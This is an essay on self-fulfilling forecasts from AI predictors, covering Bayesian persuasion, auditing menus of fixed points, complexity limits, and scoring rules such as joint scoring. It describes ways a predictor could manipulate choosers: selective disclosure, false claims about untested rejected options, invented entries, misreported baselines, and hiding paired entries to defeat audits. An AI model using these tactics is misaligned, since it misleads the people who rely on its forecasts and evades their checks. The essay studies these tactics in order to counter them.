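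In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much somebody can gain by choosing which facts come to light. In their example, a prosecutor chooses an investigation and must report the full result to a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

The judge acquits everybody if there is no investigation and convicts 30% if there is a perfect one. The prosecutor gets the most convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in every seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

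The same numbers fit a menu with one forecast plus the baseline. Suppose a city considers 100 transport plans over the years, each of which would come true if the city announced it. Thirty are good, and the city accepts a plan if it is at least 50% likely to be good. Journey times would fall under all 30 good plans and under 30 of the 70 bad ones, which are bad because fares would be ruinous. The predictor truthfully reports only whether journey times would fall.

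| What the predictor reports | Plans the city accepts | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 70 |
| Journey times only | 60 | 70 |
| Journey times and fares | 30 | 100 |

The city accepts every plan that shortens journeys because half of them are good. It makes the right decision 70 times out of 100, as often as if it had rejected every plan unread, so the predictor's information does not improve its decisions. But the information raises the number of accepted plans from 0 to 60, which benefits a predictor that favours acceptance.

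No other way of reporting could get more plans accepted, because at least half of the plans the city accepts must be good. Only 30 are good, so it can accept at most 60. A stricter city would be harder to exploit. If it required a 75% chance that a plan was good, it would accept at most 40, ten of them bad.

This limit depends on the city knowing that only 30% of plans are good. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both sides know the starting probability. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops this assumption for the prosecutor, who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. The judge still knows how common guilt is. With a predictor, the chooser is more likely to be the one who doesn't know the starting probability. If the city wrongly believed that 60% of plans were good, it would accept all 100 without reading anything about them.

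The missing fact is also easier to identify in the example than it would be in practice. A city that thought of fares could ask about them, but a real transport plan could be bad in ways that nobody at the city had thought to ask about. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about applying this model to persuasive AI, one contributor expected that defining the set of possible world states would be practically impossible in most cases.

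### Whether a predictor is bound by a rule

The prosecutor can reach 60% only if he commits to an investigation before he knows its result and cannot hide or distort what it finds. The judge must also know which investigation he chose, because otherwise she couldn't work out that a result pointing to guilt means a 50% chance of guilt.

Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is realistic in some settings. Prosecutors in the United States must by law disclose material evidence that helps the accused. Medical researchers who want to publish in a leading journal must register a trial before enrolling patients. A school can commit to a coarse grading policy even though its teachers know more about each student than the grades show.

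A trained predictor meets part of this condition. If its designers stop changing it, it follows the same rule for every question and cannot switch to another after seeing a particular plan. But the rule is encoded in its parameters, so the city may not know it. The city could test the predictor on many old plans with known results and estimate how often a favourable description went with a good plan. That would bring the predictor closer to the prosecutor's position, until the designers replaced it with a new version.

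The audited criteria that Bengio and colleagues want for their Scaffold would come closer still because, as Heitzig notes, somebody has to write them down in advance. If the criteria also covered the descriptions, the city would know exactly what a favourable description meant. The prosecutor needs the judge to have the same kind of knowledge to be persuaded, so publishing a slanted rule could make it more effective.

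Publishing the rule still helps if the city can change it, which the judge in the example cannot do. A city that reads "report journey times only" can require the predictor to report fares as well, and would then make the right decision about all 100 plans. The people who rely on the menu, or somebody acting for them, should therefore write the disclosure rule.

A predictor without commitment would not do better against this city, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that commitment gives the sender at least as large a gain as any other form of communication. So 60% is the most any predictor can achieve against a city that knows the starting probability and reasons correctly from it. Real people may not reason this way, in which case a predictor could exceed 60%.

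Partial commitment can be nearly as useful as full commitment, up to a point. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who announces a reporting rule that applies only some of the time. The rest of the time, the sender picks whatever message suits them, and the receiver cannot tell which case applies.

Suppose the predictor labels plans "recommended" or "not recommended", so that no label is strictly false. When it ignores its rule, it recommends everything. It can still get the city to accept 60 plans as long as it follows the rule at least four times in seven, because the designers can make the rule stricter to compensate. At exactly four in seven, the rule has to recommend only good plans. Below that, the predictor recommends too many bad plans under any rule, and the city stops accepting any. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that sudden collapses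 like this can occur whenever the sender (here, the predictor) can benefit from persuasion.

They also found that the receiver can gain from trusting the sender less. In their example, a government wants a firm to invest, and the central bank reports on the economy using a rule the government chooses. If the bank always follows the rule, the government chooses a vague one, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank follows the rule only two thirds of the time and the government interferes with the other reports, the government has to choose a fully informative rule to be believed at all, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

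## Why nobody can confirm that the menu is complete

A chooser can check any entry on the menu with one question. To check 0.9, she asks what the founder's chances would be after an announcement of 0.9, and the entry is sound if the answer is 0.9. She cannot confirm with one question that the menu is complete, because any forecast she has not asked about could be a missing entry.

Suppose an auditor can ask for g(p) at any p and always gets the right answer. She checks 101 forecasts, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and finds that the founder's chances match the forecast only at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. There could still be two more fixed points between 0.50 and 0.51. At both 0.50 and 0.51, the founder's chances are about eight percentage points below the forecast. If a forecast of 0.505 raised the founder's chances by nine points and the effect had vanished by 0.51, the curve would cross the diagonal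 on the way up and again on the way down. Checking in steps of 0.001 would rule out this spike but not a narrower one.

The auditor's 101 answers fit the curve with the spike exactly as well as the curve without it. Hardly anyone would expect a founder to react so differently to 50% and 50.5%, but that expectation comes from knowing founders rather than from the answers. To confirm that a menu is complete with finitely many questions, the auditor has to assume something about how people react to the forecasts she skipped.

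### Clearing a stretch of forecasts

If the slope of g is always between −L and L for some number L, each answer also tells the auditor about nearby forecasts. Let r be the gap between g(p) and p at the forecast p she asked about. If she moves a distance x from p, the forecast changes by x and g changes by at most Lx, so the gap shrinks by at most (L + 1)x. No fixed point can therefore be closer to p than r/(L + 1).

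In the founder example, g(0.5) is about 0.417, so the gap is 0.083. If L is 2, this answer excludes every fixed point within 0.028 of 0.5. Twelve well-placed questions exclude every fixed point from 0.2 to 0.7. The spike between 0.50 and 0.51 would need a slope of more than 16.

Clearing the stretch from 0.81 to 0.89 takes about 36 questions, although it is less than a sixth as long, because the gap there is never more than half a percentage point. The method also cannot clear the area right around a fixed point, where the gap shrinks to zero, so a second fixed point could lie right beside a listed one.

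To deal with those places, the auditor needs to know whether the slope of g is above or below 1. g(p) − p keeps falling as p rises wherever the slope stays below 1, and keeps rising wherever it stays above 1, so it can cross zero at most once in each such stretch. In the founder example, the slope is above 1 from about 0.41 to 0.85 and below 1 on either side. Each of these three stretches can therefore hold at most one fixed point, so a menu of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 must be complete.

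The same argument applies to any S-shaped reaction, where people barely respond to low forecasts, respond strongly to middling ones, and respond only slightly more to high ones. Such a curve crosses the diagonal at most three times, so an auditor with good reason to believe the reaction is S-shaped could confirm that a three-entry menu is complete by asking three questions.

If the slope of g is below 1 everywhere, there is exactly one fixed point. Between two fixed points a distance x apart, g would have to rise by x, but with a slope below 1 it rises by less. For the bill that passes with probability 0.3 + 0.5p, the only fixed point is 0.6, so a menu containing only 0.6 is complete. But a single fixed point leaves people nothing to choose between, and if there are several isolated fixed points, the slope must exceed 1 somewhere.

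All these arguments depend on a fact about the whole curve, which no number of answers can establish. Computer scientists who study fixed points usually assume such facts. *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds* (2026), for example, treats properties such as "g never falls" as promises about the input that the algorithm need not verify. For a menu, somebody would have to make the promise from knowledge of the people who will hear the forecast, and ordinary rules can break it. If an investment fund backs only startups with a forecast of at least 60%, the founder's chances jump at 60%, and no limit on the slope holds there. An auditor who knows about the fund can examine each side of 60% separately, but otherwise she will wrongly clear some forecasts.

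An auditor who knows only that a higher forecast never lowers the founder's chances can still find the lowest and highest fixed points. Re-forecasting from 0 climbs to the lowest, because forecasts that start below a fixed point can never pass it. Re-forecasting from 1 descends to the highest. For the founder, the first search comes within a percentage point of 0.1 in four rounds, and the second comes within a percentage point of 0.9 in six. Together, they would show that the one-entry menu that a search from the baseline produces is incomplete. These searches don't find fixed points in between, so they would not expose a menu that left out only 0.8.

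Dang, Qi and Ye (2020), in *Computations and Complexities of Tarski's Fixed Points and Supermodular Games*, studied how many evaluations it takes to confirm that a fixed point is the only one when the function never decreases. On an ordered list of N possible forecasts, finding one fixed point takes about log N evaluations, while confirming that there are no others takes about N in the worst case. With a million possible forecasts, that is around 20 evaluations to find one and around a million to rule out others. The search from both ends can be this slow because each round may move the forecast by only one step.

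### Forecasts with many parts

The founder's forecast is one number, but a city's transport forecast might give the share of seats filled on each of ten bus lines, with passengers reacting to all ten numbers. Suppose every answer clears a region 0.056 wide in each dimension, as the answer at 0.5 did for the founder. The auditor then needs 18 questions to cover a forecast of one number, 324 for two numbers, about 1.9 million for five, and about 3.6 trillion for ten. Any region the auditor skips could contain a missing entry.

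Even finding a single fixed point can take this many questions. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021) considers a searcher who sends questions in batches and wants a forecast within ε of the result it produces. With one batch and d ≥ 2 numbers to forecast, the searcher needs a number of questions proportional to (1/ε)^d in the worst case. For ten bus lines, a second batch written after the first answers arrive reduces the exponent from 10 to about 9.1, and no fixed number of further batches brings it below 9. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) proves that the number of questions still grows exponentially with the number of quantities when the searcher chooses questions at random. Accepting a rough answer doesn't always help, since *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (2025) gives an exponential lower bound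 even when the required accuracy stays fixed as the problem grows.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows a sharp boundary, similar to the one for slopes, for machine-learning models that change the data they predict. The boundary is at ρ = 1, where ρ is how strongly the data respond to the model, multiplied by a measure of how quickly the model's training loss changes and divided by a measure of how sharply that loss curves. If ρ is below 1, exactly one performatively stable model exists, and repeated retraining reaches it. Just above 1, finding even one stable model is as hard as finding an equilibrium of a general game, for which nobody knows a fast method.

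How far ρ must exceed 1 before the problem becomes hard depends on the accuracy required. On the scale Anagnostides and colleagues use, requiring an accuracy of 0.001 makes the problem hard in some cases where ρ is no more than about 1.07, even if the data respond linearly to the model. They also give a fast method that works when ρ exceeds 1 by a much smaller margin. Their exponential bound on the number of evaluations concerns models with many parameters, so it doesn't apply to the founder's single number.

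Monotone reactions are far easier to audit. If each of ten quantities has 1,000 possible levels, there are 10³⁰ possible forecasts, but Dang and colleagues' bound for confirming that there is only one fixed point grows with the sum of the levels, about 10,000. The auditor can run one search up from the lowest forecast and another down from the highest, re-forecasting repeatedly. Each round moves at least one quantity by at least one level until the search reaches a fixed point. If both searches end at the same forecast, it is the only fixed point. Otherwise there are at least two, and she still doesn't know how many lie between them.

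Bus lines might well fail the condition, because raising the ridership forecast for one line could draw passengers to it from a parallel line.

When the forecast is a written description, slope may have no useful meaning. Two descriptions of a future transport system can differ by one word, such as "free" in place of "cheap", and provoke quite different reactions. The city could ask for completeness only within a fixed format, say 20 yes-or-no features of the system. That gives 1,048,576 combinations, few enough for software to check one by one if each check is quick. With 50 features there are about 10¹⁵. Even a complete list within the format would leave out every plan that differs in a feature the format doesn't mention.

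### Counting the crossings

An auditor can sometimes prove that an entry is missing without finding it. Suppose that g is smooth, that it starts above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends below it at p = 1, and that its slope is never exactly 1 at a fixed point. The curve then crosses the diagonal downwards at fixed points where its slope is below 1, and upwards where its slope is above 1. These crossings must alternate, and the first and last both go downwards, so fixed points with a slope below 1 always outnumber the others by exactly one. If the fixed points on a menu don't fit that count, at least one is missing.

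The founder's fixed points give +1, −1 and +1. The table compares this test with the search from both ends.

| Entries on the menu | Total | Does the count reveal an omission? | Does a search from 0 and 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 1 | nothing is missing | nothing is missing |
| 0.1, 0.8 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0.8, 0.9 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 2 | yes | no |
| 0.8 | −1 | yes | yes |
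| 0.1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 0.9 | 1 | no | yes |

The count takes little work, since the auditor only has to ask about a forecast just above or just below each listed entry to see which way the curve crosses. But a predictor can easily get around it by hiding any stable entry together with a neighbouring unstable one, which few people would miss. For example, a predictor that drops 0.9 fails the test unless it also drops 0.8.

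The two tests together catch every incomplete menu in the founder example, provided that g never falls. With other curves, they can miss a pair of omitted forecasts in the middle. If the curve also crossed the diagonal at 0.3 and 0.4, a menu of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would omit those two forecasts but still pass both tests, because its total would be 1 and its lowest and highest entries would be correct. The count also misses any point where the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it.

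The test also works for forecasts with many parts. Each fixed point then has a sign, called its index, which is calculated from all the slopes at that point. Economists apply the test to market prices. *A Rigorous Proof of the Index Theorem for Economists* (2022) shows that under standard assumptions the indices of all equilibrium prices add up to 1, so the number of equilibria is finite and odd. A predictor that listed four equilibrium price levels for such an economy must have left out at least one, but the auditor can't use the theorem to find it.

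An entry with an index of −1 can never be the only one, as *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank--Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (2026) notes for equilibria in a traffic model. An entry with an index of +1 can be, but *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) notes that the indices of all the others then add up to zero, however many there are, even if there are none. The same paper says that equilibria with an index of −1 are unstable under any reasonable adjustment process. A predictor could therefore defend leaving them out because nobody would settle there, but the auditor could then no longer use the count to check the menu, not knowing what the indices of the stable entries alone should add up to.

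Counting can also prove that the menu is complete, if theory sufficiently constrains the fixed points before anybody looks for them. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (2026) uses this argument for a model of bargaining. If every fixed point must be isolated and have a positive index, there can be only one, because the indices add up to 1. For the founder, somebody would have to show that the slope is below 1 wherever the curve meets the diagonal. This is less demanding than showing that it is below 1 everywhere, but it is still a claim about points the auditor has not checked.

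### Knowing the rules in full

So far, the auditor could only ask for values of g. Research on game theory suggests that even knowing exactly how everybody decides would not, in general, be enough for her to confirm that the menu is complete.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy, which may be random. If a trusted predictor announces an equilibrium, players who expect the others to follow it have no reason to deviate, so the announcement can fulfil itself. A complete menu for a game would list all its equilibria, and anybody who knows the payoffs has, in principle, all the information needed to work them out.

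Gilboa and Zemel (1989) proved in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* that deciding whether a two-player game has only one equilibrium is coNP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. This problem is in coNP because anybody can prove a "no" by producing another equilibrium. "Complete" means that it is as hard as any problem in coNP. If every "yes" also had a short proof, NP and coNP would be the same class, and Gilboa and Zemel thought the evidence suggested that they are different.

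If the two classes do differ, some games have a single equilibrium but no reasonably short proof that it is the only one, so no amount of computing power could find such a proof. Even an honest predictor might therefore list every equilibrium and still be unable to convince anyone that the list is complete.

In *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2008) turn a logical formula with n true-or-false variables into a two-player game. The game always has one equilibrium in which both players make a default move and each earns a small amount ε. Each way of making the formula true adds one more equilibrium, in which each player earns n − 1, and there are no others. To decide whether the default is the only equilibrium, the auditor must therefore decide whether anything makes the formula true, and computer scientists know of no method that does this quickly for every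 formula.

The missing equilibria in this construction can be much better than the listed one. With 50 variables, each player would earn 49 instead of ε, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no fast method can even approximate the highest total payoff available in equilibrium. An auditor who checks only whether the menu omits something much better faces the same obstacle as one who checks whether it is complete.

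The counting test cannot help here. A player who deviates alone from the default equilibrium does strictly worse, and strict equilibria always have an index of +1, so a menu containing only the default passes the test whether or not the formula can be true. Counting all the equilibria does not help either. There is one more equilibrium than there are ways to make the formula true, and Conitzer and Sandholm show that counting those ways is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

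According to the catalogue in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), deciding whether a three-player game has a second equilibrium is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Dang and colleagues have a similar result for a single reaction function that never decreases. If the auditor has the function as a computer program, confirming that it has only one fixed point is coNP-hard, even when the possible forecasts form a single ordered list, so reading the program does not generally spare the auditor from evaluating it at every forecast.

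These results concern the hardest cases as problems grow, and many real questions are small or have helpful structure. If two players have three options each, there are only 49 combinations of options they could be mixing between, and a simple calculation settles each one. With 20 options each, there are about a trillion. Conitzer and Sandholm note that programs that guess these combinations often find an equilibrium quite quickly in practice, but a complete menu must include every equilibrium.

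Gilboa and Zemel also showed that deciding whether a game has only one correlated equilibrium takes polynomial time, which usually makes it feasible for large games. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator picks a combination of moves at random and privately tells each player their own part, and nobody gains by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so if the auditor finds only one correlated equilibrium, she has proved that there is only one Nash equilibrium. If she finds more, she still can't tell whether the menu is complete. A fast test that sometimes proves completeness and is otherwise inconclusive is probably the most she can hope for in large games.

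### Asking a rival predictor

Designers could reward a second predictor for finding missing entries instead of trying to prove that the menu is complete. The second predictor can prove that an entry was omitted with the same single question that checks any entry. *Joint Scoring Rules* puts predictors in a zero-sum competition, where one gains only what another loses. Designers could apply the same principle here by moving a fixed number of points from the first predictor to the second for each confirmed omission. The two together would then gain nothing by agreeing to keep an entry hidden.

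The rival's failure to find a better outcome is much weaker evidence than a discovery would be. Suppose the menu omits a better outcome for one question in five, and the rival finds four out of five of these omissions. If it reports nothing, the chance that a better outcome is missing falls from 20% to about 5%. If a second rival with the same success rate also reported nothing, the chance would fall to about 1%, but only if its misses were independent of the first rival's. If it misses exactly the same outcomes as the first, the chance stays at about 5%.

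Different predictors seem likely to fail in similar ways, though this is an argument and not an experimental finding. They may learn from much the same data, and their designers may use the same standard search methods. For example, ten rivals that all re-forecast from the founder's baseline of 0.4 will all report 0.1. Designers can at least prevent this by giving each rival different starting points or a different method, and by having one of them search from both 0 and 1.

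Errors in g are harder to deal with. The discussion above assumed that the auditor got correct values of g, but the first predictor and the rival both have only estimates. If the rival uses the first predictor's estimate, an error of half a percentage point can make both miss 0.8 and 0.9, and their agreement would wrongly seem to confirm that the menu is complete.

If the rival makes its own estimate, the two predictors may disagree. The rival may estimate that the founder's chances after hearing 0.9 would be 0.9, which would mean the menu is missing an entry, while the first predictor estimates 0.895. As long as nobody announces 0.9, no outcomes can show which estimate is right.

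The auditor can allow for such errors if she knows how large they might be. If each value of g could be off by up to e, an answer rules out fixed points only within a radius of (r − e)/(L + 1), and only if the gap r is larger than e. At 0.5, an error of half a point reduces the radius only from 0.028 to 0.026. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the same error makes the method useless because it is larger than the true gap.

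She could then ask the predictor to report every stretch where its estimated curve comes within half a point of the diagonal, along with the fixed points it found. Even with the estimate that was half a point too low, the predictor would flag everything from 0.8 to 0.9. The menu would still list only one forecast, near 0.09, but the founder would know there might be others in that range and could ask somebody to study it more closely before she chose.

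## Forecasts for outcomes people do not choose are never tested

If the chooser rejects an entry, no outcome can show whether the predictor described it correctly, as with the disputed estimate for 0.9. The predictor can therefore describe rejected entries falsely without hurting its track record.

For example, a city might have to announce one of two transport plans. Plan X would succeed with probability 0.60 and plan Y with probability 0.05. The city picks the plan for which the predictor reports the higher probability of success. The designers grade the predictor by squared error, but only on the plan the city carries out.

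An honest predictor leads the city to choose X and has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A predictor that reports 0.01 for X and the true figure for Y leads the city to choose Y, and its expected squared error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The second predictor gets a better score even though it cuts the city's chance of success from 60% to 5%. Its false figure for X is never tested because the city does not choose X.

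Overpraising Y would work less well, because the predictor would have to report something like 0.61 for Y to beat an honest 0.60 for X, and its expected error would rise to about 0.36. Scoring therefore protects the city against exaggerated praise for the plan it picks, but the predictor can still unfairly criticize the rejected plan without penalty.

The founder has the same problem if her menu contains 0.1 and 0.8. The predictor scores better if she announces 0.1, so it gains by claiming that 0.8 would not be self-fulfilling. It might say, for example, that founders who hear 0.8 grow complacent and nearly always fail. If she believes this, she announces 0.1, and no outcome contradicts the claim because 0.8 is never announced.

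An honest predictor can do similar damage by mistake. Suppose it puts X's chance of success at 0.04, which is too low. The city picks Y, Y does about as badly as forecast, and nobody has a reason to revisit the figure for X. If the predictor instead overestimates Y's chance at 0.70, the city also picks Y, but a few failures in similar cities will expose the mistake. Over many choices, errors that make good options look bad are the most likely to go uncorrected.

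*Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, gives the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care only to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast for these patients is self-fulfilling, so a menu would be empty. If the unit asks instead for one forecast with extra care and one without, the predictor scores best by truthfully reporting 90% without it and falsely reporting an even higher figure with it. The doctors then withhold the care, the patients die at the forecast rate, and nobody can check the false forecast.

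### Entries nobody is expected to pick

False descriptions also defeat the rules about menu length. In the example with outcomes A to E, a minimum of three entries kept an honest predictor from getting D. A predictor that can invent entries could add a false forecast, F, and describe it as worse than E. The chooser would then pick D from {D, E, F}, and nobody would find out that F was false.

Even a complete menu does not stop the predictor from steering people's choice. The predictor could list all five outcomes, falsely describe A, B and C as disasters, and describe D and E accurately.

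The right to refuse the whole menu still helps, but less than when the predictor had to report accurately. The chooser prefers the baseline to D, so she would refuse D if it were described accurately. But once she announces a forecast, nobody sees what would have happened without one, so the predictor can misreport the baseline too. A founder who is told her baseline is 0.05, when it is really 0.4, will accept a forecast of 0.1. Designers can detect the false baseline if they record outcomes for founders who get no forecast.

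A predictor can also add a dominated entry, one that is worse than another entry in some way the chooser cares about and better in none. For example, it might add a plan with the same journey times as Y but higher fares. A chooser with a fixed ranking ignores this entry, though it still counts towards the menu's minimum length. People who judge options by comparing them with the options around them may find Y more attractive beside it. The entry need not be real, since hardly anyone will pick it and find out.

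### No ordinary score removes the incentive

Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied a single predictor and a decision maker who always takes the option with the best forecast. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that this decision maker gets both the best option and an honest forecast for it. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the predictor's score depends on its accuracy and not on whether the outcome was good.

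Squared error illustrates the conflict. If the predictor reports honestly, its expected squared error is highest for an option with a 50% chance of success and falls to zero as the chance approaches 0% or 100%. When all the options have chances above 50%, the city's favorite also gives the predictor its best score, but when all are below 50%, the predictor's ranking is the reverse of the city's. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, has the same defect. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the options succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, and reporting the first as 0.2, below the second, raises the predictor's expected score from −0.69 to −0.56.

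An asymmetric rule can avoid the result by rewarding the predictor more when the plan succeeds. Designers must then state in advance how good every outcome is, and the rule yields less information. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) credits Oesterheld and Conitzer with showing in 2020 that, when reports drive the decision, designers can truthfully elicit only the expected value of the recommended option.

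*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) attributes the failure to the advice changing which outcome people observe, and lists several repairs. One is to grade forecasts against a proxy, or against something that people can observe before they decide. For example, the city could have engineers estimate the cost of both plans and grade the predictor's cost estimates against theirs. This would catch a lie about building costs but not one about how passengers would react to the announcement, and that reaction is what makes a forecast self-fulfilling.

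*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) notes that earlier work on forecasts for decisions assumed that experts did not care which option people took. Another fix, for experts who do care, is a payment that could offset their stake in the decision. But setting that payment requires knowing the stake, and nobody knows it when the predictor's goal is unknown.

### Trying every option at random

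Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), found a way to make honest forecasts optimal for every option. In the markets they studied, experts take turns revising a forecast and earn a reward for improving on the previous one. Without their method, an expert can profit by lying. For example, a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time, and the market currently gives A 60% and B 80%. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she says so, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because she has not improved the forecast for B. If she pretends that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A and she profits from having corrected the forecast for A.

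This expert wants the manager to pick the option she knows more about than the market does, even if she has no preference for predictable outcomes.

To remedy this, the decision maker must give every option some chance of selection, and the designers must divide the predictor's score by the probability that the selected option would be chosen. The predictor's expected score then equals the total it would get if people carried out every option once and graded each forecast.

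If the city follows the higher figure 90% of the time and picks the other plan 10% of the time, honest reporting gives an expected adjusted error of 0.24 + 0.0475, or about 0.29. Reporting X as 0.01 raises it to about 0.64. The remedy needs both the randomising and the division. With the same randomising but no division, lying would still reduce the predictor's expected error from about 0.22 to about 0.10.

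Chen and colleagues also prove that a score can make every expert strictly prefer to report their own belief only if every option has some chance of selection. If an option has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same reward from any given report, so they cannot strictly prefer different reports.

The drawback is that people must sometimes carry out an option they believe is bad. If the city picks Y one time in ten, its chance of success falls from 60% to 54.5%. Picking Y one time in a hundred lowers that chance much less, but the designers must then multiply the error on Y by 100. If the forecast gave Y a 5% chance and Y succeeded, the adjusted error would be about 90. As the chance of trying an option approaches zero, the largest possible payment grows without limit.

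Long menus make this worse. Chen and colleagues calculate the smallest chance that each option needs by dividing the largest unadjusted payment by the budget. If that payment is one unit and the city wants to pick the best of 100 plans 90% of the time, the other 99 share the remaining 10% equally, which requires a budget of about 990 units. If 95 of the plans are bad, the city would carry out a bad one nearly one time in ten.

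An AI developer can give a predictor as many points as it likes, but testing forecasts for bad options requires people to sometimes choose those options. If 10,000 founders could all have received a self-fulfilling forecast of a 0.9 chance of success, and designers give 1% of them a forecast of 0.1 instead, about 80 more companies will fail. A city that announces one plan a decade has even less room for experiments. Chen and colleagues themselves doubt that a manager would credibly commit to hiring the slower developer at random. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that testing very unlikely options requires enormous amounts of training data.

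*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses the same division in simulated learning. It sets the score to zero for any option that had no chance of selection, so the formula also works for choosers who never randomise. However, forecasts for the options they reject are still not tested.

### Making predictors compete

Hudson avoids most of this drawback by asking two or more predictors about every option. Each predictor's score is its accuracy on the selected option minus the average accuracy of the other predictors, which makes the competition zero-sum.

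If the chosen option is easy to predict, both predictors become more accurate by the same amount, so neither gains an advantage by steering the city towards Y. The table shows what happens when the city judges each plan by the most favourable forecast it receives.

| Predictor 1 reports (X, Y) | Predictor 2 reports (X, Y) | City picks | Expected score of predictor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.05 | X | 0 |
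| 0.01, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.05 | X | −0.35 |
| 0.60, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.05 | Y | −0.72 |
| 0.01, 0.05 | 0.01, 0.05 | Y | 0 |

In the last row, both predictors lie about X and neither loses. But this is not an equilibrium, because either one could report 0.60 for X, lead the city to X and gain 0.35 from the other.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this scheme, the decision maker picks the best option and every predictor forecasts it honestly. The proof doesn't require designers to say which outcomes are good. It also doesn't require randomising, whereas scoring a single predictor would require it to get the same guarantee. Hudson also shows that any symmetric scoring rule with this guarantee must have the same zero-sum form, so the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

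The decision maker must also combine the forecasts suitably. Judging each option by its most favourable forecast works for any number of predictors, though people may dislike ignoring the less favourable ones. Averaging works with two predictors if the decision maker's preferences satisfy the Independence axiom, which holds for anyone who maximises expected utility. With three or more, averaging can fail because one honest predictor may be unable to outweigh the rest. An earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules* restores the guarantee by occasionally leaving a random predictor out of the average. Designers could also pick one predictor at random and choose the option it forecasts most favourably.

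The guarantee is weaker for rejected options, because a predictor gains nothing from either lying or telling the truth about them. Hudson points out that a very inaccurate forecast is risky, because a rival might lure the decision maker to that option and profit from the error. In the city's case, this threat barely constrains the first predictor. To lure the city to Y, the rival must forecast more than 0.60 for it, which is further from the truth than any figure the first predictor could give without making Y the favourite. Under squared error, the first predictor can therefore report anything between 0 and 0.60 for Y without letting the rival profit. Under the logarithmic score, the rival could profit only from reports below about one in 60 million. The city still picks X, but it cannot rely on the menu to learn how good Y was.

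Designers who need honest forecasts for every option could have the decision maker pick an option on which the predictors disagree, whenever there is one. A predictor that lies about any option then risks having that forecast tested. But real predictors nearly always differ slightly, so the decision maker would nearly always pick an option because of disagreement rather than because people want it.

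A better compromise is to randomise only among options that look acceptable. Hudson shows that, under certain conditions on how the decision maker randomises, this makes honest forecasting strictly better for every option that might be chosen. The city could alternate between several promising plans and learn the truth about each without trying a disastrous one. Forecasts for the excluded plans would remain unreliable, though the city would know that those plans were bad enough to exclude.

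### When the competitors know different things

These proofs assume that all predictors know the true probabilities. In *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a LessWrong post about the same work, Hudson explains how the scheme can fail without that assumption. If a rival knows nothing and assigns every outcome the same probability, its error is the same whatever people choose, so the informed predictor again benefits from steering them.

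Suppose the city averages the forecasts and the ignorant rival reports 0.5 for both plans. If the informed predictor is honest, the city picks X, and the predictor beats its rival by only 0.01. If the informed predictor instead reports 0.01 for X, the averages become 0.255 for X and 0.275 for Y, so the city picks Y and the predictor wins by about 0.20.

Designers could use two copies of the same model, which would have the same information. Although the copies will usually answer alike, each would have to treat the other's answer as fixed, and Hudson calls ensuring this an open problem. Copies also share their mistakes, and rivals that search for missing entries are most useful when they differ. This conflicts with Hudson's proof, which requires them to have the same information.

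Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would work when predictors have private information, and became sceptical that one exists. Such a rule is hard to find because a predictor is rewarded for its forecast of an option given that people choose it, and their choice reveals something about what the other predictors know. Hudson conjectures that predictors could reach a shared view by repeatedly exchanging forecasts, but has not ruled out that they would mislead each other in early rounds.

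*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) has a more encouraging result for cases where one player knows more than the other. It constructs a zero-sum game in which the better-informed player's optimal strategy gives the least weight to the best option. Someone who knew that strategy could identify the best option without seeing what the other options would have led to. The city would then know which plan to pick, but not what to expect from the other plans.

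Designers must also reward the margin of victory, not just winning. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* cites work from 2023 showing that winner-take-all prizes push forecasters towards extreme forecasts. A company that trained several predictors and kept only the most accurate would create a winner-take-all contest.

### What the experiments found

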